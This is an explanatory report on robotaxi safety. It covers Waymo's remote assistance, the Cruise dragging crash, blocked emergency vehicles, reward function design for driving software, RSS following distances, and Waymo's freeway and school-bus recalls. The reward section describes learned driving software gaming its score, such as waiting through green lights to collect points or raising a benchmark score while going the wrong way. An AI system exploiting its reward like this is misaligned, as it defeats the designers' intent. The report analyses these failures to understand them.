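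Waymo replies that its agents do not steer or monitor the cars. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and is then available to any car that sends another.

Even without data on the number of requests, Waymo's staffing figures show that its remote agents cannot be driving the cars. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo (2026). That staffing provides about 706,000 minutes of attention a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if the agents are never idle. They also spend some of that time checking whether a car is clean or empty.

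Karpathy's remark is more convincing as a claim about dependence on human help. A ten-second answer from a person may determine whether a car finishes its trip or blocks a street, so a service can need very little human attention and still fail without it.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries, and Cruise lost its California permits because of the crash.

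Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic, which is a normal fallback after a minor scrape because a stationary car may cause a second crash. A camera on the car's left side had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of them. A human driver would have known that they had hit someone and would probably have got out to look.

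Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the next month and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. It estimated that a similar event could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles without the change. Its cars had covered only about five million miles without a driver, so the company could easily have tested on the road for years without discovering the fault.

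### The San Francisco power cut

Staying put can also be the wrong response. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at the dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of intersections.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), they were stalled for at least two minutes. The figure is probably a count of stops rather than separate cars, because Bloomberg counted only about 1,200 Waymos in the whole San Francisco area nine months later.

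Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that they could go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This time a surge of requests created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers.

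A queue like this grows quickly. If each answer takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait more than four minutes. On a normal day, cars need help at different times, so a small staff can serve thousands of them. The power cut made many cars need help at once, much as a shared software error makes two sets of brakes fail together.

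The backlog also kept a 911 dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes on Waymo's line for first responders, KQED reported. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation, according to SFCTA. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

Waymo suspended the service that evening. It then updated the whole fleet with information about regional outages so that cars hesitate less at dark intersections. It also revised its emergency procedures, gave hotline staff more training and began to sort problems by urgency. But at a city hearing in March, its representatives would not say how many extra staff it had for surges or how long the cars had blocked traffic. They also said that having staff in the Philippines had made no difference, which is plausible because an extra tenth of a second of delay does not explain waits of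 several minutes.

On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars again stopped in traffic lanes, among crowds leaving a fireworks show, and trapped city shuttle buses behind them. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes the head of the firefighters' union, who said that when the first car in a line does not know what to do, the rest become "paperweights". The traffic lights had not failed this time, so the December update would have helped little. Waymo said it had served other large events successfully, including World Cup matches.

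### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

A stranded car can be dangerous when it blocks an ambulance. By early August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Cars had blocked routes to emergencies and fire station entrances, and some had driven into areas where crews were working. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin.

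In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders and told companies to focus on fixing it immediately. Some of the cars had failed to respond to flares, smoke or flashing lights. Misread police signals are a related problem. These reports show that the problem has lasted for years, but they do not give a rate per mile or compare the cars with human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances.

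Firefighters can phone Waymo and ask remote staff to move a car, but San Francisco's deputy fire chief said firefighters cannot always get through and staff sometimes cannot move the car. Since July 2026, California has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Emergency services can also send a digital order closing off an area, and the company must then direct its cars out of or around that area within two minutes, according to FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. The order should keep cars that can still drive away from a fire, but it will not move one that has stalled.

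Another state law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, deals with stalled cars more directly. From July 2028, companies must provide technicians who can go to the scene, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reported that companies will also face penalties when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. That limit is generous, since someone in cardiac arrest can die within minutes.

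## What is the software trained to achieve, and how can that go wrong?

Engineers have to assign a value to everything a car does, because a computer cannot follow an instruction such as "drive safely" until someone turns it into a calculation. They usually do this with a reward function, a formula that scores the software's driving during training in the simulator. A planner can also use such a formula on the road to choose between paths. In both cases, if the formula rewards the wrong behavior, more capable software will do more of it.

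Companies rarely publish the reward functions used for cars that carry passengers. Most published evidence comes from academic experiments in simulators, where cars crash far more often than robotaxis do. These experiments are good evidence of how reward functions fail, but they provide little evidence of how often a Waymo or a Tesla drives badly because of its reward function.

### Weights as exchange rates

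A typical reward function adds up four kinds of term:

score = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collisions − w₃ × discomfort − w₄ × broken traffic rules

Engineers choose each weight, w, and together the weights determine how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. If a metre of progress earns 1 point and crossing a solid line loses 20, crossing the line raises the total score whenever it gains the car more than 20 metres.

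*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts published formulas into these four categories. It found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort. The first three columns below draw on the review, and the last follows from the arithmetic.

| Term | Common calculation | Weakness | If the weight is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Fixed penalty per crash | A slow scrape costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed | The car never sets off |
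| Progress | Distance covered, or speed | Can reward driving away from the destination | The car takes risks to save time |
| Comfort | Penalty for sharp acceleration or braking | Can conflict with safety | The car brakes too gently in an emergency |
| Traffic rules | Penalty for speeding or leaving the lane | Covers only simple rules | The car waits indefinitely behind a parked truck |

Some published weights look absurd when converted into distance. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the formula from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The formula gave 1 point per metre of progress, deducted 2 points for moving fully onto the sidewalk, and deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. Wrecking the car therefore cancelled out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. The software still had a reason to avoid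 crashing, because a crash ended the trip and stopped it from earning more points.

Newer formulas penalise crashes more heavily, but they are no easier to interpret. One in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has nine terms, with weights of 3 for collisions, 0.05 for comfort and 0.0025 for speed. A crash is a single event, whereas the smaller terms can add up at every step of the simulation. At ten steps a second, 0.0025 points a step add up to 3 points in two minutes, the same as the collision weight. Nobody can therefore tell from the weights alone what trade-offs the car will make.

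### What crash rate makes driving worthwhile?

Suppose the software scores +1 for finishing a trip, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If the probability of a crash is q, the average score for setting off is (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. This is higher than the score for staying parked whenever q is less than 1 in 11. Software that maximises its average score would therefore set off even if one trip in twelve ends in a crash.

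At the break-even point, the car finishes ten trips for every crash. On the six-mile journey across San Francisco, that is one crash every 63 miles, counting the crashed trip as half a journey. Human drivers have about one police-reported collision every half a million miles. To move the break-even point to that rate, the designers would have to make the crash penalty more than 80,000 times the reward for arriving.

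Knox and colleagues call this break-even point an indifference point, and they calculated it for real reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten in depth, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine gave enough information to score three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one that never leaves the parking space.

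In seven of the nine, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. With the CARLA formula, for example, a one-kilometre trip that ended in a wreck at the halfway point earned 501 points, and staying parked earned none. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where this matters less.)

The other two formulas rank the three trips correctly, but their indifference points were one crash every 1.02 kilometres and one every 0.11 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than even the lower of these rates.

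The figure of 0.11 kilometres came from a formula for crossing an intersection that used the same +1 and −10 as the example above. It also deducted 0.01 points every fifth of a second to discourage delay, so waiting out the 20-second time limit lost a full point. This deduction raised the crash probability below which driving scored better on average than waiting from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 6. The same arithmetic can make a car drive into an obstacle that blocks its lane, if the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for the collision.

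Indifference points are one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Four of them identify definite faults:

- The formula rewards a way of driving instead of a result.
- It ranks trips in an order that people would reject.
- It makes too much risk worthwhile.
- It contains a loophole that the software can learn to exploit.

The rest are warning signs, such as a formula that leaves out an outcome or counts one twice, weights the designers tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

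Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded or penalised particular ways of driving. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. All eight teams that explained how they chose their reward weights had adjusted them until the car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way can work with the team's algorithm and roads but fail after longer training or in another town.

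Designers can easily leave something out of the formula because driving affects people who are not in the car. A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), complains of robotaxis honking as they park for the night. A formula with only the four terms above includes no penalty for noise that wakes the neighbours.

An indifference point describes the crash rate that the formula makes worthwhile, and the trained cars did not necessarily crash that often. Low penalties also have a practical reason, which is that a car crashes constantly at the start of training, so a realistic penalty may teach it to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. That seems right, since the danger a crash poses to other people does not depend on the stage of training.

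### When the score rises and the driving gets worse

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) identifies a loophole in a popular reward function for the CARLA driving simulator, which gave the car points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target was zero, so a stationary car received full points for as long as the light stayed red. The simulator's lights were red for long periods and green for short ones, and some versions of the software learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Most stopped doing this with further training, but the finished software still slowed down as it approached green lights.

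The replacement formula gives points only for completing the route, up to a total of 100, so a car cannot gain more by waiting. Speeding and other lesser violations multiply the points by a factor below 1, and a crash ends the trip. The old formula produced better driving when the software trained on small batches of data, but with batches four times as large, software trained with the new formula reached a driving score of 38 out of 100, compared with only 2 for the old one. After training on 300 million simulated steps, software using the new formula scored 64.

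The new formula still fails the parked-car test. It deducts only 1 additional point for a crash, so a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and one that stays parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that the software would not learn early in training to avoid driving. Evidently, a formula can be good for teaching a car to drive without being useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

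Benchmarks cause a related problem when developers train on them. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied a widely used score for planned paths:

score = (no at-fault crash) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Every item runs from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies by the first two items, progress can't make up for hitting another vehicle. But the formula gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that matched on the scored items. One path in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 metres on average, and the mean difference in score within a pair was about 0.00002.

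They then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. One version of a planner named ReCogDrive improved its score from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with the direction of traffic, which the score did not count, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so behavior left out of the score can get worse but does not always do so. On a newer version of the benchmark that counts direction, ReCogDrive's score also rose, but by less than half as much. The planner had probably improved overall, though by less than the original score indicated.

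### Learning the goal from people

Instead of choosing weights, engineers can let the software learn from recordings of human driving. The examples of badly chosen weights seem to strengthen Tesla's argument that values are easier to learn from data than to write down. But the recordings include human faults. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes a San Francisco resident who admits to rolling through stop signs when she thinks it is safe. Software that copied her would do the same, perhaps without her judgement of when it is safe. Engineers can remove such examples, but they then need to write the definition of good driving that they were trying to avoid.

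An algorithm can also infer a reward function from recordings by finding one that would explain them. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check the inferred function without already knowing the correct one. Their tests can still expose some errors, because a learned reward function has an indifference point too.

Another option is to ask people to rate possible paths and reward the software for staying close to the ones they liked. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two loopholes in a score of this type. The score checks the car's position only three and five seconds ahead, so the path can stray between those two moments. It also counts only the rated path that gives the best result, so the software can aim for the one that is easiest to match. Both loopholes come from the formula that turns people's ratings into a score. The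 paper's training formula instead checks the position every second and averages over the rated paths.

### Ranked rules

When goals are weighted, a large enough gain on one can outweigh any loss on another. A strict ranking of rules prevents this. The software compares two paths on the most important rule first and moves on to the next rule only if they tie, so no gain in comfort can justify a collision.

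The order of the rules decides what the car does. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in a lane beside a double yellow line. If "do not obstruct traffic" ranks above "do not cross the line", the car goes round the truck when the other lane is clear. If the order is reversed, it waits. The designers also have to rank a police officer's gestures above the traffic lights. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a November 2026 recall that involved this kind of instruction.

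If the software ranks safety strictly above every other goal and compares exact crash probabilities, it will always keep the car parked, because almost any movement carries some risk of a crash. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal. Choosing that threshold is much the same decision as choosing the crash penalty in a weighted sum, although the threshold is easier for an outsider to find and question.

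### A hard limit on following distance

Engineers can also impose safety as a limit instead of including it in the score. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical version of five common-sense rules. A car should not run into the one in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where it cannot see well, and it should avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

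For the first rule, RSS imagines that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at the worst possible moment. The car behind speeds up until it responds, and then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

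Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² behind and at most 8 m/s² in front:

- During the response time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop, which makes 65.4 metres in all.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

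The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel.

If the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distances with a computer-checked proof.

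The proof is useful because it holds however the planner works, even if the planner is a neural network that nobody fully understands. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the normal planner drives until the gap becomes too short, then a simple backup controller takes over and brakes.

The assumptions are demanding, however. The front car must not reverse or brake harder than B. The rear car must know the gap and both speeds, and its brakes must deliver at least b. Even then, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop others from hitting it.

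Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing B is a compromise. If the software assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the gap in the example would grow to 65 metres, and normal traffic would be impossible if every car kept that gap. They want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that the real values vary and that the car often does not know them. In the example, if worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows from 40 to 59 metres. A car that cannot measure its own grip must always keep the longer gap, or the guarantee will sometimes fail. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a 59-metre gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

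Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or icy roads, which covers weather the car can recognise but not an oil patch it has not detected. The critics are right that RSS cannot prove a real car safe. Its advantage over a weighted sum is that its assumptions are in units such as metres and seconds, so engineers can measure them and regulators can argue about them.

### A reward for keeping out of danger

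*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) puts the RSS distance inside a reward function. Most reward functions penalise crashes but not near misses. This one surrounds each vehicle and obstacle with an elliptical danger zone. The penalty is greatest where a collision is unavoidable and falls almost to zero at the edge. One version of the zone has a fixed size, and another grows with speed according to the RSS formula. For vehicles on crossing paths, the formula uses the time left before a collision instead.

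The researchers also ranked the objectives and converted the ranking into weights. Progress and danger are near the top, driving style has a quarter of their weight, and comfort has a sixteenth. The researchers ranked progress high because the car might learn never to move if progress came last, as it often does in strict rankings.

They trained cars in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights, and tested them at three intersections that the cars had not encountered before. These are the averages over three levels of traffic:

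| Outcome | Without the danger term | With the danger term |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 48.6% | 60.7% |
| Collided | 50.7% | 29.6% |
| Left the road | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ran out of time | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary reports a 21% reduction in collisions, which is a drop of 21 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms. But cars left the road far more often, which cancelled nearly half the gain. A plausible explanation is that the danger zones pushed cars away from other vehicles and off the road.

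The danger term improved the driving but did not solve the problem that Knox and colleagues identified. The car earns up to 1 point for arriving and loses 1 point for a crash at top speed. If we ignore the points it gains and loses on the way, setting off is worthwhile whenever the probability of a crash is below one half.

### Should a robotaxi always obey the law?

Waymo's cars used to drive timidly, sometimes waiting for minutes behind badly parked vehicles and hesitating too long when merging, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). Waymo deliberately changed this. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, told Bindley that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco.

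People noticed the difference in how Waymo's cars drove. Bindley reports that one pulled away at a four-way stop alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, and that another began accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front end. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn in front of them. A resident also passed on a friend's account of a Waymo making a rolling stop, though the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

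Ludwick's defence is that traffic rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now go round a stopped delivery truck as a person would. This is a good argument for passing the truck, but it does not justify the U-turn, because nothing in Bindley's account suggests that another rule required it. Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents.

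Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* argues that self-driving cars should strictly obey traffic law. It suggests that Waymo's good safety record is probably due to caution and deference, and that one company should not interpret traffic law for itself. Comparing crash rates before and after the cars became more assertive would test the claim about caution. The objection to a company interpreting the law for itself would still apply even if the more assertive cars were just as safe.

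An assertive car also has to interpret the scene correctly. Going round a stationary queue is sensible when a delivery truck is at the front. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that on November 6, 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 looked for a way past traffic that the highway patrol was holding back. A timid car would probably have stayed in the queue whether or not it recognised the police operation.

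Regulators should probably publish the exceptions they will accept, such as crossing a painted line to pass an obstruction when the road is clear. RSS offers a partial model. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as separating acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and treats the boundary as a question of what a society accepts. Regulators could set that boundary through the RSS values, but the following-distance formula doesn't help with stop signs or U-turns.

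Penalties affect what companies have reason to build into their software. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totaling $65,065. The fines averaged about $110, which a company could treat as a cost of picking up passengers. Knox and colleagues warn against basing a reward function on legal penalties, because a fine does not account for the harm to everyone else.

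When a driverless car committed a moving violation, California police used to have no driver to ticket. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), since July 1, 2026, they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the Department of Motor Vehicles then reviews. The department holds the manufacturer responsible for correcting the behaviour. If the cause is in the driving software, the correction has to reach every car that runs it.

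## Why did robotaxis keep driving into closed freeway lanes?

Waymo had to correct its whole freeway fleet in June 2026, after cars drove into lanes road crews had closed. By October, cars were entering closed lanes again, and in November California barred them from its freeways. The best evidence of the causes is in the recall reports Waymo sent to NHTSA. Such a recall is a legal notice of a safety defect. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it can repair them with new software or restrict where they drive, and they usually stay in service in the meantime.

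### From the Phoenix ramps to the California ban

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more did the same on April 19. An internal safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where crews were working. The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. On June 8, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive themselves on freeways, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

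The sources differ on when the cars returned to freeways. Waymo wrote in the July version of its report that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, four days before the last car received the new software. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on July 29. Waymo may have driven on freeways for a month before carrying riders there again, though it does not distinguish between the two in its report.

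Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's article on the second freeway recall (26E086), *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On November 6, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain to make such entries less likely. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones. Waymo added further restrictions on November 10 and 11.

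California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued its ban on November 11 and announced it on November 17. It said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban covers both driverless testing and rides. It will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

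Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). On November 19, it filed the new recall, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The interim remedy is to keep them off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy as of November 30, Rivers reported.

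The department's main example was a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, which three cars entered. The date is uncertain. Rivers puts it a day before a separate incident on November 6, which would make it November 5. But it may have been November 9, when the recall report also lists three entries into a construction zone. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the Burlingame entries as separate occasions, whereas CBS News describes a single incident. If November 5 is right, those cars are probably among the eight, and their entry would explain why Waymo narrowed the domain the next day. On either date, the recall report shows that three cars entered a closed lane after the domain had changed.

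### Did the cars miss the cones or misjudge them?

Waymo attributed the May entries to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", not recognising the construction zone, or both. This explanation leaves room for three different faults:

- The software did not detect the cones or signs.
- It detected them but did not work out that the lane was closed.
- It classified the lane as closed but entered anyway, because avoiding something else mattered more in its calculations.

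An earlier Waymo recall involved simply a failure to detect objects. Between 2022 and 2024, the company's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers because the software sometimes missed thin objects, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

On May 18, by contrast, seven cars passed between the cones. This suggests that the software detected the cones as objects to steer around but didn't treat the row as a barrier. People understand that a row of cones closes a lane, even though a car fits through the gaps. If the software doesn't make that inference, a planner that scores paths on collision risk and progress could favour the closed lane, because it often has less traffic. Waymo's checking layer is meant to block illegal paths, but it can't recognise a path as illegal if the software has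 classified the closed lane as open.

Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards", but there are good reasons to give such hazards a lot of weight. 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026) describes a clip that Waymo's co-chief executive posted that same month. A car hit a freeway wall in Los Angeles and stopped in the path of a Waymo, which steered around it. Software that can do this has to find empty space quickly and use it, which could also lead it through the gap between two cones.

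Waymo wrote only that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp signs, so the software may have missed the signs or misread them. In the Bay Area, the evidence suggests that the software detected the cones but misinterpreted them, prioritised wrongly, or both. Misinterpretation and wrong priorities are hard to tell apart from outside. For example, if the software estimates a 40% chance that a lane is closed, whether the car enters depends on how the planner weighs that chance against the risk from a truck braking ahead.

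### Why the June update did not hold

The June update addressed both faults Waymo had named. It made the cars better at recognizing freeway construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Alongside the update, Waymo got better at identifying planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

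Even so, the update clearly did not solve the problem. Waymo listed 11 entries in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, compared with 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. The rate per mile may have fallen, since the fleet had grown and freeway service had spread to Austin.

One likely reason is that Waymo defined the problem too narrowly. The June recall covered construction zones, while the November recall covers closed freeway lanes in general. According to Tiền Phong, the eight entries up to November 6 involved lanes closed off by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. A lane blocked by a patrol car after a crash is not a construction zone and would not be on a list of planned roadworks. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the three cars on November 9 drove into a construction zone marked with cones, which the June update was supposed to prevent.

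Another reason is that a fix for a rare problem is hard to test on the road. Waymo listed no entries into closed lanes in the two months between when riders returned and October 1. Even if the update had changed nothing and the cars still entered closed lanes once a month on average, there would be a 14% chance (e⁻²) of two months without an entry. Simulation can supply many more closures, but Waymo's simulator shares an underlying model with its driving software, so it may not generate the closures that the software misreads.

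The November 6 restriction had a different weakness. Waymo can keep cars out of thick fog by checking the weather, but to keep them away from closed lanes it has to know where those lanes are. Road agencies publish some closures in advance, but the car has to recognise the rest itself, and that ability had failed. Waymo eventually avoided the problem by keeping its cars off freeways altogether.

### School buses

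Waymo's clearest account of its cars having the wrong priorities is about school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on when they should have kept waiting for a school bus. Its software includes features that stop the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so it moved the car on. The features were in the software before that release, but their faulty ranking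 of priorities did no visible harm until engineers changed the predictions.

Waymo noticed that school bus violations were increasing and sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025. It reported no collisions. But Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one of the 19, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

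Some of those five cars may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo was still sending it out. But the unfinished rollout cannot explain the violations over the following year. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations it is examining came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The violations may not all have the same cause. In the case the NTSB examined, for example, the car relied on wrong information from a remote agent.

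### Floods, hand signals and the traffic break

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car only slowed down before driving in. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. Waymo did not explain why the car kept going, but the software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping in a fast lane.

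That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather limits to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads that might flood. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. The restriction may not have covered those streets, because it applied only to fast roads.

The hand-signal failure occurred partly because the software did not retain an officer's order to stop while the officer was out of sight, although it can keep track of a cyclist who disappears behind a van. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

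This is the only collision that Waymo has linked to the fault. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same one, in which a Waymo moved off at an Austin intersection where police were directing traffic. The collision in that report was at 8 mph, with no reported injuries. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19, together with the closed-lane recall.

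Also on November 6, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all traffic so that a crew can clear debris. A Waymo approached the stopped vehicles, moved briefly onto the shoulder and edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars. It stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Waymo has not published a cause. The software must have detected the patrol cars, since the car manoeuvred around them, but it may have classified them as slow vehicles to overtake.

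The table lists the most likely fault in each case. Where Waymo has not given a full explanation, the entry is inferred from how the car behaved.

| Situation | What the software detected | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, 2022–24 | Often nothing | Detection |
| School buses, 2025 | The bus and its stop signals | Moving out of the bus's way took priority over staying stopped |
| Ramp closures, April 2026 | Unclear | The software missed or misread the signs |
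| Flooded road, April 2026 | Water that might be impassable | The car slowed when it should have stopped |
| Officer's signal, May 2026 | The order to stop | The order lapsed when the officer was hidden |
| Coned-off lanes, May 2026 | Probably the cones | Misinterpretation, wrong priorities or both |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Probably the patrol cars | Misinterpretation |

In these cases, only the chains and gates physically blocked the car's way. A driver had to know what the cones, the stop arm or the officer's raised hand meant, and how long it applied. Deep floodwater is a physical danger too, but a flooded road can still look flat and empty.

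Waymo's cars have to tell when to wait and when to go, because more caution would solve only part of the problem. The cars in the cases above moved when they should have waited, but in the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets by waiting when they could have gone. If Waymo simply made its cars hesitate more, fewer would enter closed lanes but more would get in the way of ambulances.

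### One mistake, thousands of cars

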